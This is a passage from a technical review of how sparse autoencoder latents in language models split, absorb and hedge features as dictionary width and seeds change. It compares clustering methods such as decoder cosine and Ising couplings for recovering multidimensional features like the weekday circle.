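2. Make a copy with 64 extra latents, and train both versions on another 250 million tokens.
3. For each original latent, take the difference between its decoder directions in the two versions.
4. Measure how much of this difference lies in the subspace of the new latents, and subtract the amount that lies in the subspace of 64 random directions.

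The *hedging degree* is the average over the original latents. It fell with width and was much higher in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it stayed above zero in every SAE tested, up to 65,536 latents. In a separate case study, a single latent added to an SAE with 8,192 responded to stylesheet links in web pages. The existing latent that lost most of this direction tracked the "rel" attribute, which pages use for such links, so the new latent appears to have separated a child feature from its parent.

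Chanin and colleagues argue that absorption can't explain these changes, because it doesn't alter the general latent's decoder direction. But tiling might explain some of them. When a circle gains a latent, the neighbouring latents shift, and the shift has a component along the new latent's direction. For continuous features, the hedging degree may therefore include some ordinary splitting.

### Does absorption keep spreading?

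Giving the SAE a second latent for the same parent and child replaces hedging with absorption. Chanin and colleagues conclude that using a narrower SAE to avoid absorption only brings back hedging. The earlier study *A is for Absorption* also found more absorption in wider SAEs when it compared Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that the damage is temporary. In their theory, the model builds its activations from a fixed set of one-dimensional "atomic" features. They prove that an SAE with enough latents and the right sparsity has a latent for the parent and one for each child, so a general latent that disappears as the dictionary grows should return when it grows further. They tested this with TopK SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on two embedding models (models that turn a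 whole text into one vector). For prefixes that begin with "a", they recorded how often the general latent fired on words with each two-letter prefix:

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the SAE with 2,048 latents, the latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had each absorbed part of the "a" direction. Peng and colleagues express every direction in terms of the latents of their largest SAE. If the latents of that largest SAE are at right angles to each other, their figures imply a cosine of about 0.4 between the general latent and each of the three, and about 0.15 between any two of the three, so no pair would pass a threshold of 0.5.

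When the general latent returns, its co-activation links can return too, but the decoder similarity within the family almost disappears. Among latents for prefixes beginning with "a", the median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 in a dictionary of 32,768 latents to 0.008 in one of 131,072. Decoder clustering might therefore work best at an intermediate width, where the latents still share an absorbed component, and miss the family in the dictionary that represents each member most cleanly.

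The dip in the general latent may be caused by the number of latents active per input rather than by width. The SAEs with up to 4,096 latents had 32 active per input, the next three sizes had 64, and the two largest had 128. When Peng and colleagues raised the number to 128 in the smaller SAEs, the dip disappeared. Zhang, Lin and colleagues likewise found that absorption at a single width depends heavily on how many latents are active. Anyone who compares groups across widths should therefore also check how the limit on active latents changes.

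### What persists across widths

Peng and colleagues also tested how many latents persist as the dictionary grows. For each latent in a dictionary of 4,096, they looked for a one-to-one match with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 in each of the five larger dictionaries. About 73 percent had a match in all five for one embedding model, and 69 percent for the other. When latents were matched by activation correlation, the figures were 60 and 66 percent. More common features were more likely to persist.

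That result is compatible with the 43 percent of latents that had no close counterpart in GPT-2, because a growing dictionary can keep most of its old latents and still consist largely of new ones. Leask and colleagues checked which of the larger dictionary's latents were already in the smaller one, while Peng and colleagues checked which of the smaller dictionary's latents remained in the larger ones.

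The theory behind the second study predicts that common features come first. If feature $i$ is active with probability $p_i$, and the features are numbered from most to least common, then an SAE with $m$ latents recovers it whenever

$$p_i \ge C\sum_{j>m}p_j ,$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on $m$. A feature is safe, in other words, if it is common enough compared with everything that doesn't fit in the dictionary. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantees only a vanishing fraction of the latents in a large SAE, although their simulations recovered many more. The theorem also assumes the correct sparsity and one direction per feature, so it makes no direct prediction about how an SAE represents a circle.

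A high survival rate for individual latents also does not imply a high survival rate for whole groups. If each latent persisted with a probability of 0.7, independently of the others, a group of seven would survive whole about 8 percent of the time. The actual rate could be higher, since latents for equally common features may tend to persist together, but none of these studies measured how often whole groups survive.

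### What persists across seeds

Two SAEs of the same width can also differ because their training started from different random values, usually set by a seed. A group that changes between seeds would be unreliable even if width had no effect. Leask and colleagues found that 94 percent of latents in one GPT-2 SAE had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in another SAE of the same size (presumably trained from a different seed). But their criterion allows several latents to share a counterpart, so it can hide differences in how the two SAEs divide a feature.

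Suvorikova and colleagues used a stricter comparison. They weight each latent by its share of the dictionary's total squared activation, then find how to move the weights of one dictionary onto the other with the smallest total penalty. The penalty per unit of weight moved between two latents is $2(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is their activation similarity. Each latent can receive only as much as its own weight, which prevents many latents from all being matched to the same one.

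For five small SAEs trained on the same data from different seeds, the average cost was between 1.03 and 1.05 on a scale from 0 to 2, which corresponds to an average similarity a little under 0.5. The method is designed to spread weight over several partners, so even comparing an SAE with itself gives some cost, and the average overstates how much the SAEs differ.

One pair of latents, from SAEs trained with different seeds, looks like a case of feature splitting. Both latents fire on words such as "mom" and "dad". Almost 99 percent of the first latent's weight went to the second, but this made up only 55 percent of the second's weight. So the first SAE apparently uses several latents for what the second SAE assigns mostly to one.

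In larger tests on GPT-2 small and two other models, Suvorikova and colleagues ranked the latents by total squared activation. The strongest latents, which made up half of the total, accounted for 16 to 29 percent of the cost, while the weakest, which made up a tenth, accounted for 28 to 40 percent. Groups and singletons made of weak latents therefore most need checking against a second seed.

### Settings that create changes of their own

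Some changes in the groups come from the clustering and not from the SAE. If researchers always ask for 1,000 clusters, as Engels and colleagues did for GPT-2, the average group has 25 latents in a dictionary of 24,576 and 98 in a dictionary of 98,304. Groups appear to grow fourfold whatever the new latents represent. Increasing the number of clusters in proportion to the dictionary keeps the average constant, but this assumes that the number of features grows as fast as the number of latents, which Michaud's model leaves open.

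Keeping a fixed percentage of edges has a similar effect. If the top one percent of pairs are kept, each latent has on average four times as many neighbours in a dictionary of 65,536 latents as in one of 16,384. A minimum firing rate can remove a feature entirely. If a latent that fires on 1 percent of inputs splits into three that each fire on a third of those inputs, the 0.5 percent floor that Gagvani and colleagues used would discard all three.

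A fixed cosine threshold also has a different effect as the dictionary grows, because the spacing between related latents changes. When more latents tile a circle, neighbours are closer, so a threshold that broke the ring at one width can keep it connected at the next. The prefix family showed the opposite pattern in the largest dictionary. One threshold can therefore make continuous features look more unified with width while families of separate features look more fragmented. Crowding among random directions does not explain these changes. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the nearest neighbour of a random direction has a cosine of about 0.11 among 768 others and about 0.16 among 98,304, both far below any threshold in use.

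Thresholds don't transfer well between models either. Leask and colleagues had to lower their threshold for novel latents from 0.7 in GPT-2 to 0.4 in Gemma Scope before it separated helpful additions from redundant ones. They could choose the threshold by its effect on reconstruction error, but researchers who cluster latents usually have no such outside measure.

### Comparing groups across widths

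A fair comparison needs the same model layer, the same text and, as far as possible, the same criterion for choosing clustering settings at each width. It can then follow three steps, which work even when the two dictionaries have different numbers of latents.

The method for matching latents between SAEs should allow one latent to correspond to several. Leask and colleagues link latents in different SAEs when the cosine similarity between their decoder vectors passes a threshold, and treat each connected set as a unit. Suvorikova and colleagues' transport method gives graded matches instead, and can be used to calculate what fraction of one group's weight goes to another.

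**Compare the members.** Let $G$ be a group in the smaller dictionary, $M(G)$ the set of its matches in the larger one, and $H$ a group in the larger dictionary. Their Jaccard overlap is

$$J=\frac{|M(G)\cap H|}{|M(G)\cup H|}.$$

If seven weekday latents each split in two and the new ring of fourteen stays in one group, $J$ is 1 when each original latent is matched to both of its halves. With one-to-one matching, $J$ is only 0.5, even though the group has lost nothing.

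In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) use the same ratio to compare the sets of latents that fire on different inputs to a single SAE. They report that these sets change in ways that do not match human judgements of how much the meaning has changed. Their result concerns different prompts rather than different widths or seeds, but it is a reason to use the same text for both dictionaries whenever the matching relies on activations.

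Principal angles measure how closely the subspaces spanned by two groups' decoder directions align. Let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span one group's decoder directions, and define $V$ the same way for the other group. The singular values of $U^{\top}V$ are the cosines of the principal angles. The smallest angle is between the closest pair of directions in the two subspaces, the next is between the closest pair at right angles to the first, and so on. If all the angles are zero, one subspace contains the other. This comparison still works when two SAEs place their latents at different points around the same circle. With seven latents in each ring and an offset of half a step, every latent is equally close to two in the other ring, so one-to-one matching is arbitrary, but both rings span the same plane.

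Large groups need more care because large subspaces must overlap. In GPT-2's 768-dimensional space, any two 400-dimensional subspaces share at least 32 dimensions. Comparing only the main directions of each group's reconstructions avoids much of this overlap, and random groups of the same size provide a baseline.

Membership and angles together can help distinguish the four effects of width. Pure splitting adds latents but keeps the angles near zero. A new feature adds dimensions and leaves the old subspace unchanged. When absorption removes a general latent from its group, the new subspace usually lacks one of the old dimensions. When a wider dictionary reverses hedging, the old latents may all still have matches, but their directions change. For example, a latent that had mixed in one other feature at a quarter of the strength of its main feature turns by about 14 degrees.

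## Which similarity measure recovers groups best?

No single measure recovers every kind of group. Decoder cosine has found real circles in language models, and co-activation finds latents that fire together, but neither directly links latents on opposite sides of a tiled feature. Ising couplings can, because a strong tendency not to fire together also counts as a link. In a comparison on a language model, Ising couplings gave much clearer groups than decoder cosine, but the comparison covered only nine latents, and the way researchers chose them probably put decoder cosine at a disadvantage.

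### The Ising method

The Ising model comes from physics, where it describes a magnet as many small units that each point up or down and influence one another. In their study of concept manifolds, Bhalla and colleagues treat latents as the units. Their method has four steps:

1. **Binarise the activations.** Set $s_i$ to 1 if latent $i$ fires on an input and to −1 if it doesn't, ignoring how strongly it fires.
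2. **Fit fields and couplings.** Find the numbers $h_i$ and $J_{ij}$ for which this formula best matches the observed firing patterns:

$$p(s)\propto\exp\Bigl(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Bigr)$$

3. **Cluster the couplings.** Take the absolute value of each $J_{ij}$ and divide the latents into communities with the Louvain algorithm, a close relative of the Leiden algorithm.
4. **Check the dimension.** Run principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation, on the activations of each community's latents. A sharp drop after the first few components suggests a low-dimensional feature.

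The field $h_i$ accounts for how often a latent fires, so a latent that fires on almost everything gets a large field and small couplings. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures only the direct link between two latents, so it should be close to zero if they fire together only because both tend to fire with a third latent.

Fitting the formula directly would require a sum over all $2^n$ firing patterns of $n$ latents. Bhalla and colleagues instead maximise the pseudo-likelihood, which measures how well the model predicts each latent from the others:

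$$P(s_i=1\mid\text{others})=\frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl(-2h_i-2\sum_{j\neq i}J_{ij}s_j\bigr)}$$

This is a logistic regression, a standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome. The extended Bayesian information criterion penalises complexity, favouring models that omit couplings which barely improve the predictions.

### Why avoidance can link latents

With only two latents, the coupling follows from the four counts used for the phi coefficient:

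$$J=\tfrac14\ln\frac{m_{11}\,m_{00}}{m_{10}\,m_{01}}$$

Suppose that two latents each fire on 0.1 percent of tokens. If they fire together twice as often as chance predicts, $J$ is 0.17 and the phi coefficient is 0.001. If they fire together half as often as chance predicts, $J$ is −0.17 and phi is −0.0005. Both phi values are close to zero. If the latents never fire together, phi is only −0.001, but $J$ goes to minus infinity unless a penalty keeps it finite.

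Taking the absolute value then makes a strong negative coupling count as much as a strong positive one. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of the same research by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind it, gives an example from temperature. One latent, labelled "Cold weather and its effects", fires at one end of the temperature range, and another fires on extreme heat. They should rarely fire on the same token, so a method that uses only positive links has to connect them through latents for intermediate temperatures. A negative coupling can connect them directly.

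The PCA check may undo some of this advantage. Bhalla and colleagues apply it to the latents' activations, not to the vectors that the decoder builds from them. If $m$ equally common latents tile a circle without overlap and fire at constant strength, their activations vary equally in $m-1$ directions, so the variance doesn't drop sharply after the second component. The decoded vectors would still lie in a plane. Applied literally, the check could therefore reject a circle that negative couplings had revealed.

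### The synthetic test

The artificial data that Bhalla and colleagues used to study capture and dilution also provided a test of the Ising method, because the correct groups are known. Each of the 48 shapes (six variants of each of eight types) had a randomly oriented subspace in a 128-dimensional space. The limit on active latents, $k$, again ranged from 3 to 25. When the fit succeeds, a plot of the couplings shows a separate block for each shape.

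When few latents were active, the blocks were weak because different shapes shared latents. The blocks were clearest when $k$ was about 8 to 16. Above that range, the SAEs used too many latents for each shape, so each shape's block broke into pieces. Bhalla and colleagues also decoded the method's groups, and the results reproduced the geometry of all eight types of shape.

The best range is higher than four active latents, the number at which the SAEs captured the shapes best. This is probably because each test input combined four shapes, each occupying 2.6 dimensions on average. About ten active latents would therefore provide one latent for each dimension of each shape, enough for latents of the same shape to fire together.

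In at least three ways, the benchmark is easier than a language model:

- The shapes need only 126 dimensions in total, so they could all fit into the space without sharing any. Language models are thought to represent far more features than they have dimensions.
- Each input combined shapes at random, so no shape was the parent of another and none regularly appeared with another. The SAEs had no hierarchy to absorb.
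- The latents fired often. With $k=8$ and 512 latents, an average latent fires on 1.6 percent of inputs, and two unrelated ones coincide about 244 times per million. In an SAE for Llama 3.1-8B with 64 active latents out of 32,768, they coincide only about four times per million.

The fragmentation at high $k$ is the result most relevant to real SAEs, if these mostly dilute their features as Bhalla and colleagues believe.

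### Nine latents from Llama

The comparison on Llama 3.1-8B used three known features: colours, days and temperature. For each one, Bhalla and colleagues took the three latents that a supervised procedure had ranked highest. They then compared the nine latents with five measures:

- **decoder cosine**;
- **conditional co-activation**, the probability that one latent fires given that the other does;
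- **Pearson correlation** between the strengths of the two activations;
- **pointwise mutual information**, the logarithm of how much more often two latents fire together than chance predicts;
- **Ising couplings**.

Ising couplings and conditional co-activation gave the cleanest blocks, while decoder cosine similarity and Pearson correlation failed to separate the features. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that latents belong together because they fire together, not because their decoder directions are similar.

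Nine latents are too few to support such a general conclusion. They form 36 pairs, only nine of which belong together, and Bhalla and colleagues judged the outcome from plots of the similarities. Their choice of features also made the task easier for co-activation. Hex colour codes, weekdays and temperatures tend to appear in different texts, so latents for different features would seldom fire together. Days and months would have been harder to separate because they often appear in the same sentence.

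The selection procedure may also have put decoder cosine at a disadvantage. If Bhalla and colleagues chose these nine latents as they do for the restricted $R^2$, by repeatedly taking the direction that best explains the remaining variation, the procedure favoured latents that point in different directions. In the idealised ring of seven weekdays, if Monday were chosen first, Tuesday would explain 61 percent of the remaining variation in the plane and Wednesday 95 percent. The procedure would therefore choose Wednesday or Saturday, which are equally far from Monday and have a cosine of −0.22 with it. Decoder clustering could still group the full ring by linking neighbours, but the selection would have left those neighbours out.

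Latents that perfectly tile a feature never fire together, so they would score zero on conditional co-activation. Since that measure succeeded, the latents within each block must have fired together fairly often. The test therefore did not need the Ising method's ability to link latents that fire together less often than chance. Conditional co-activation did about as well with much less computation, because it requires only counts, whereas an Ising model of 32,768 latents has 537 million possible couplings. One weakness of conditional co-activation is that a latent that fires on half of all tokens would score about 0.5 with every unrelated latent.

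Bhalla and colleagues also ran the Ising method without preselecting latents, on a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 latents. It recovered communities for temperature, colours and political bias, and an unanticipated one that tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. They do not name days of the week among the recovered features. They call regrouping after training "possible but unreliable", and Goodfire is developing other architectures because it doubts that regrouping is the most efficient approach.

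#### A group that isn't a feature

Latents can also fire together without sharing a concept. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the extremely large activation values that language models often produce at the start of a text. In the middle layers of ten models, these values put 70 to 99.9 percent of all variance along one direction. TopK SAEs used several dozen latents or more to reconstruct this direction, and almost none of those latents reappeared when training started from a different seed. In Llama 3.1-8B, 62 such latents fired almost exclusively on the first token.

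Clustering by co-activation would probably join these 62 latents into one tight group, and the Ising method might too. Their shared direction also raises their decoder cosines, though usually not enough to link them. If 30 percent of each latent's squared length lies along that direction, it adds 0.3 to their cosine. Leaving out the first token reduced the direction's share of the variance from 97 to 3 percent in Llama 3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B.

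### What decoder clustering has found

The best evidence for decoder cosine is still the circles in GPT-2. Engels and colleagues ranked all 1,000 clusters by combining their two scores for irreducibility. The clusters for days, years and months came 9th, 15th and 28th, although the scores use no information about what the latents mean. Combining the scores differently dropped the month cluster to 105th but put the other two in the top 12. An automatic test could therefore pick out groups formed by decoder cosine, although how easily depended on the test.

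The latents in a typical decoder cluster share much less structure. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* clustered the same GPT-2 and Mistral 7B dictionaries and counted the principal components needed to cover 80 percent of the variance among each cluster's decoder directions. The median cluster had 2.18 latents per component in GPT-2 and 1.67 in Mistral 7B. Seven weekday latents in a flat ring would need two components, or 3.5 latents per component, while latents at right angles to one another would have roughly 1.25 to 1.5. Most clusters therefore share some structure, but in Mistral 7B only slightly more than unrelated directions would.

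#### Comparing clusters with random groups

Decoder clustering can use shared subspaces instead of a cosine threshold. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, sorted about 16,000 latents from Gemma-2-9B into groups that each lie close to a common low-dimensional subspace. Two latents that point in quite different directions can share a group, provided that enough other latents lie in the same subspace. Levinson then looked for groups whose reconstructions form a triangle or a higher-dimensional equivalent. A position inside such a shape could represent a mixture of the possibilities at its corners.

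Thirteen clusters passed this screening, compared with three random groups from a partition with the same distribution of sizes. Levinson then tested whether a position in the shape predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than any single latent in the group. Five of the thirteen clusters passed this second test on at least one of two sets of inputs. None of the three random groups passed in the listed results, although one is described as passing in a caption. This difference is weak evidence because all three random groups would fail about 29 percent of the time even if real and random groups were equally likely to pass. The difference in how many groups passed the screening is better evidence that decoder directions contain real structure.

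#### Scoring the subspaces

In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) tested SAE clusters against known computations in GPT-2 small. They clustered latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors and turned the clusters into perpendicular subspaces that together cover the whole activation space. They replaced the contents of one subspace at a time with activations from a text that differed in one piece of information, such as the previous word. If a single subspace holds that information, replacing its contents should change the model's output much more than replacing the contents of the others.

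They measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every subspace has the same effect and close to 1 if one subspace has nearly all of it. They consider anything above 0.6 satisfactory. The average covers five tests, each scored on the raw effects, the effects divided by each subspace's dimension, and the effects divided by its variance:

| Source of the subspaces | Average Gini coefficient |
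|---|---|
| Four simple baselines, such as random rotations and PCA | 0.21–0.38 |
| Clusters of SAE latents | 0.56 |
| Huang and Hahn's own method, trained directly on activations | 0.71 |

The gap between the SAE clusters and Huang and Hahn's own method comes almost entirely from the two adjustments. On the raw effects, the SAE clusters average 0.68 and the other method averages 0.69. Dividing by dimension lowers the SAE clusters' average to 0.42, while the other method's is 0.71. The SAE clusters therefore gathered each piece of information mostly into one subspace, but that subspace was large.

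The score of 0.56 is also the best of 13 settings, whose scores went as low as 0.31. One of the two best settings divided the dictionary into only ten clusters. These are far too few to isolate the latents for weekdays, so the test mainly concerns broad categories of information. Huang and Hahn also tried clustering with a similarity threshold, but this produced a few large clusters and many tiny ones, and no setting gave a usable set of subspaces.

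### Whether the results conflict

Grouping latents by decoder cosine recovered weekdays in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B but failed to separate them from colours and temperatures in Llama 3.1-8B. Besides using different models, Engels and colleagues started from the whole dictionary, where neighbouring latents can link a whole ring into one group, while Bhalla and colleagues used three latents per feature. Decoder cosine may therefore work when latents cover a feature densely but fail for the same feature when only a few are available.

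Other evidence suggests that the type of model matters. Michaud and colleagues found that in the vision model Inception-v1, a meaningful fraction of latents pointed in nearly the same direction as another latent. In language models, such pairs mostly involved dead latents. If the Inception-v1 latents tile shared features, decoder clustering should work better there than in language models.

Bhalla and colleagues claim that decoder directions carry no special information about a feature's shape. This is sound for captured features but weaker for finely tiled ones, whose neighbouring latents usually share much of their direction.

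### How much text the Ising method needs

The Ising method can use avoidance between latents only if there is enough text to detect it. The estimates below are calculated from idealised cases, not measured. Suppose again that ten latents tile a feature that is active on 1 percent of a million tokens, this time weekdays, so that each latent fires on 1,000 tokens. If they fired independently, two of these latents would coincide only about once in the whole text, so finding no coincidences would not show that they avoid each other.

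Suppose the dictionary also has a general latent for "day of the week", which fires on all 10,000 weekday tokens. Within those tokens, two independent latents that each fire 1,000 times would fire together about 100 times, so finding no overlap is overwhelming evidence that two latents fire together less often than chance. The Ising fit can use this evidence because it predicts each latent from all the others. When the general latent is on, "Monday" fires 11 percent of the time if "Tuesday" is off and never if "Tuesday" is on.

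Absorption weakens this evidence by silencing the general latent on exactly the tokens that matter:

| Tokens considered | Number | "Monday" fires | "Tuesday" fires | Expected together by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All text | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| General latent on, no absorption | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| General latent on, each day absorbs it half the time | 9,000 | 500 | 500 | 28 |
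| General latent on, both days always absorb it | 8,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a million tokens, 32,768 latents and the setting that Bhalla and colleagues used, a coupling has to improve the log-likelihood by about 12 to outweigh the usual complexity penalty. When two latents never fire together, their coupling improves it by roughly the number of coincidences expected by chance. The fit should therefore find the link in the second and third rows, but not in the first or last.

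More text can compensate for a missing general latent. Without one, the same two latents would need about 13 million tokens, far fewer than the 500 million that Bhalla and colleagues used to train their SAEs. Latents ten times rarer would need about 1.6 billion tokens.

However, "Monday" also doesn't fire with latents for unrelated topics such as chemistry, and more text doesn't solve this problem. A general latent that hasn't been absorbed helps here too. If it has a negative coupling to the chemistry latent, that single coupling largely explains why none of the ten weekday latents fires with chemistry, so the model needs few direct couplings between them and chemistry. If every day absorbs the general latent, that coupling no longer explains the pattern, and "Monday" may have negative couplings to chemistry as strong as its coupling to "Tuesday". The clustering step is then less likely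 to keep the weekdays together.

The latents for "short" and "starts with S" show the same ambiguity. At the frequencies assumed earlier, they would fire together about 10 times per million tokens by chance, but with complete absorption they never do. Given enough text, a negative coupling could therefore link the two, which neither phi nor decoder cosine is likely to do. But "short" also never fires with a latent for "starts with T" or any other letter, so after absorption the lack of co-firing doesn't show which letter it belongs with.

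Bhalla and colleagues rely on a theorem that a coupling is zero exactly when two latents are independent given all the others. The theorem concerns true probabilities rather than estimates from a sample, so it doesn't establish how much text the method needs. It also requires every possible firing pattern to have nonzero probability. A TopK SAE violates this requirement because it never activates more than $k$ latents. Latents that tile a feature without any overlap also violate it, and this is the case where negative couplings should help most. The method may still work in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

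An older result does give a sample size. *High-dimensional Ising model selection using ℓ1-regularized logistic regression* (2010) proves that a similar fit can recover the correct links, under certain assumptions about the data, with a number of samples on the order of

$$d^2\log p,$$

where $p$ is the number of variables and $d$ is the largest number of direct links that any variable has. Doubling a dictionary from 32,768 to 65,536 latents raises this by only 7 percent if $d$ stays the same. If splitting also doubles $d$, the requirement roughly quadruples. The formula omits a constant factor, which could be very large when each latent fires on only one token in a thousand, so it can't confirm that a million tokens are enough.

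## Is a recovered group one multidimensional feature or a family of related features?

Even when a group is complete, it can be unclear whether it is one multidimensional feature or several related ones. Seven latents that each cover part of the weekday circle tend not to fire together, because a token names only one day. A "fruit" latent and the "apple", "banana" and "pear" latents that have absorbed it also tend not to fire together. The weekdays would be one two-dimensional feature, while the fruits would be four related one-dimensional features. Firing patterns and decoder similarity can look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires testing the group as a whole.

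### Why a ring and a family look alike

Absorption can give a family of related features the same average Ising coupling sign as a single multidimensional feature. In a ring whose tiles never overlap, every coupling is negative, so the average sign is −1. Now consider a family with one general latent and three children that never occur together. Without absorption, the general latent has a positive coupling with each child and the three pairs of siblings have negative ones, so the average is 0. If every child absorbs the parent, all six couplings become negative and the average drops to −1, the value Bhalla and colleagues expect for a shattered feature. A shattered feature should also have many more latents than dimensions, which a group of four fruit latents does not, but researchers usually don't know the dimension in advance.

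Decoder directions don't distinguish the two cases any more clearly. Neighbouring weekdays in the idealised ring have a cosine of 0.62, while full absorption gives a cosine of 0.71 between a general latent and its child, and 0.5 between two siblings. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats high similarity between parent and child latents in a toy model as a sign of absorption. But the model's own representations of parent and child concepts may also be similar. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports an average cosine of about 0.72 between the vectors for parent and child concepts such as "mammal" and "dog". Every dog is a mammal, so a vector for everything the model represents about dogs should include the mammal part.

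In the same measurements, the difference between a child and its parent is roughly perpendicular to the parent, and two siblings' differences from their parent have a cosine of about −0.30. The children are therefore spread around the parent's direction. The weekday clusters that Engels and colleagues found have a similar layout. Their first principal component is usually an overall intensity, and the circle appears in the second and third.

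How closely a family of sibling features resembles a single circular feature depends on the number of siblings. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) arranges siblings as a regular simplex, in which all points are equally far apart. Three siblings form an equilateral triangle in a plane, just as three evenly spaced points on a circle do. Seven siblings would need six dimensions, whereas the seven days of the week can be arranged on a circle in two.

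Larger groups also differ in the pattern of their cosines. Measured from the centre, any two of seven points in a regular simplex have a cosine of −0.17. On the weekday ring the average over all pairs is also −0.17, but the individual values fall with calendar distance, from 0.62 for adjacent days to −0.22 for days two apart and −0.90 for days three apart. The order among the members is therefore informative, and a clustering method that only checks which cosines pass a threshold discards most of that information.

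### Two scores for irreducibility

Engels and colleagues turn their definition of a multidimensional feature into two scores, one for each way in which a feature could come apart. The **separability index** is

$$S(f)=\min_{R}\, I(a;b),$$

where $R$ is a rotation that divides the feature $f$ into parts $a$ and $b$, and $I$ is their mutual information. A value near zero means that some rotation makes the parts almost independent, as with latitude and longitude. A high value rules this out.

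The **ε-mixture index** is

$$M_\varepsilon(f)=\max_{v,\,c}\; P\Bigl(|v\cdot f+c|<\varepsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot f+c)^2]}\Bigr).$$

In two dimensions, $v$ and $c$ define a line, and the index is the largest share of the data that fits in a narrow band around any such line. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the band extends on each side of the line by a tenth of the data's typical distance from it. A high value suggests that the feature is often one-dimensional, as when each breed of dog has its own direction, while a low value rules this out.

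Engels and colleagues compute both scores in two dimensions. For separability, they try 1,000 angles and estimate the mutual information on a 40-by-40 grid. For the mixture index, they search for the best band by gradient descent. A GPT-2 cluster often has more than two dimensions, so they project its reconstructions onto four planes (principal components 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5) and average the scores.

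That shortcut removes some of the difference between a family and a ring. Suppose seven equally common siblings have directions at right angles and never occur together. In the six dimensions that these points span, a hyperplane can pass through six of the seven, which gives a mixture index of 0.86. That high value agrees with Engels and colleagues, who use this arrangement as their example of a mixture. In a two-dimensional projection, however, a line usually passes through only two of the points, so the index falls to about 0.29, the same as for seven weekdays on a circle.

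#### How the known circles ranked

Ranking the clusters by the separability index times one minus the mixture index put the GPT-2 circles for days, years and months 9th, 15th and 28th. Months placed much lower in the alternative ranking, which sorted the clusters by each score separately and kept each cluster's better position.

Three random clusters would almost never all rank in the top 28, but the team had not recognised the other 25 as circles. The top-ranked clusters that the team plotted all showed clear patterns when coloured by the current token. However, a family of related words could also produce such a pattern and get a high score from the projections. A high rank is therefore a reason to inspect a cluster, but it doesn't settle whether the cluster is one multidimensional feature or a family of related features.

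It is also unclear from the scores why so few interpretable features turned up. The clustering may be weak, or such features may be rare. Engels and colleagues also suggest that most of them may have more than two dimensions. They note that their definition is purely statistical and does not depend on how the model uses a feature.

### Two small groups, scored by hand

A worked example of how the scores respond to a missing latent uses a ring of seven equally common weekdays, with one latent per day and no overlap. Treating the days as exact points is fairly realistic, because Engels and colleagues saw nothing between adjacent weekdays in their GPT-2 clusters.

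The family has one parent and three children, all at right angles to each other and of strength 1, as in a toy hierarchy by Chanin and colleagues. Each child occurs on 15 percent of the parent's inputs. If we also assume that no two children occur together, the parent occurs alone on 55 percent. The scores below for the complete family use the plane with the most variance. As in the original procedure, the scores exclude inputs on which no latent in the group fires.

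| Group | Share of variance by component | Mixture index | Separability (bits) | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, all seven latents | 50%, 50% | 0.29 | 1.95 | 1.39 |
| Ring, one day missing | 60%, 40% | 0.33 | 1.58 | 1.06 |
| Ring, only three neighbouring days | 93%, 7% | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Family, all four latents | 39%, 39%, 22% | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| Family, parent missing | 50%, 50% | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
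| Family, one child missing | 61%, 39% | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

With all latents present, the scores separate the groups well. Absorption makes no difference here, because the scores depend on the reconstruction, and the parent and child latents add up to the same points whether or not the child has absorbed the parent. But the family's separability of 0.88 bits is misleadingly high. Engels and colleagues treat values below 0.5 bits as a sign that a feature is separable, so by this score alone the family would count as irreducible. Measured in all three of its dimensions, the family would have a separability below 0.1 bits and a mixture index of 0.85, which together clearly indicate a family.

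#### Can a missing member make a true feature fail?

Losing one of the ring's seven latents has little effect. The other six still span the plane, and the ring's ranking score stays about four times as high as the family's. The loss matters even less if the tiles overlap, so that two latents reconstruct each point of a continuous circle. Points near the gap collapse onto the spokes of the two neighbouring latents, but the best band lies elsewhere on the circle, so the mixture index is 0.22 whether or not the latent is missing.

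A true feature fails when clustering recovers only a fragment of it. If clustering returns only three neighbouring days, both scores are the same as for the three children without their parent. With two days, the reconstruction is two points, which always lie on a line, so the mixture index is 1 and the separability is 0. A researcher would then discard part of a real circle as a pair of one-dimensional features. Some procedures never score such fragments; Huang and Hahn, for instance, ignored clusters of three or fewer latents when they extracted subspaces.

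The family changes more, and in a less predictable direction. If its general latent is missing, the reconstruction loses the inputs that contain only the parent, and the three children form a triangle in a plane. The ranking score rises slightly, so this incomplete family looks a little more like a true multidimensional feature than the complete family does. If a child is missing instead, the score falls almost to zero.

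A wider dictionary may recover the general, or parent, latent. Peng and colleagues studied hierarchies of prefixes, places and species, and recovered every level best in their two largest SAEs, with about 65,000 and 131,000 latents. Finding the parent would not prove that the group is only a family of related features, because weekdays also have a parent. "Some day of the week" is active whenever "Monday" is, and the seven individual days can still lie on a ring.

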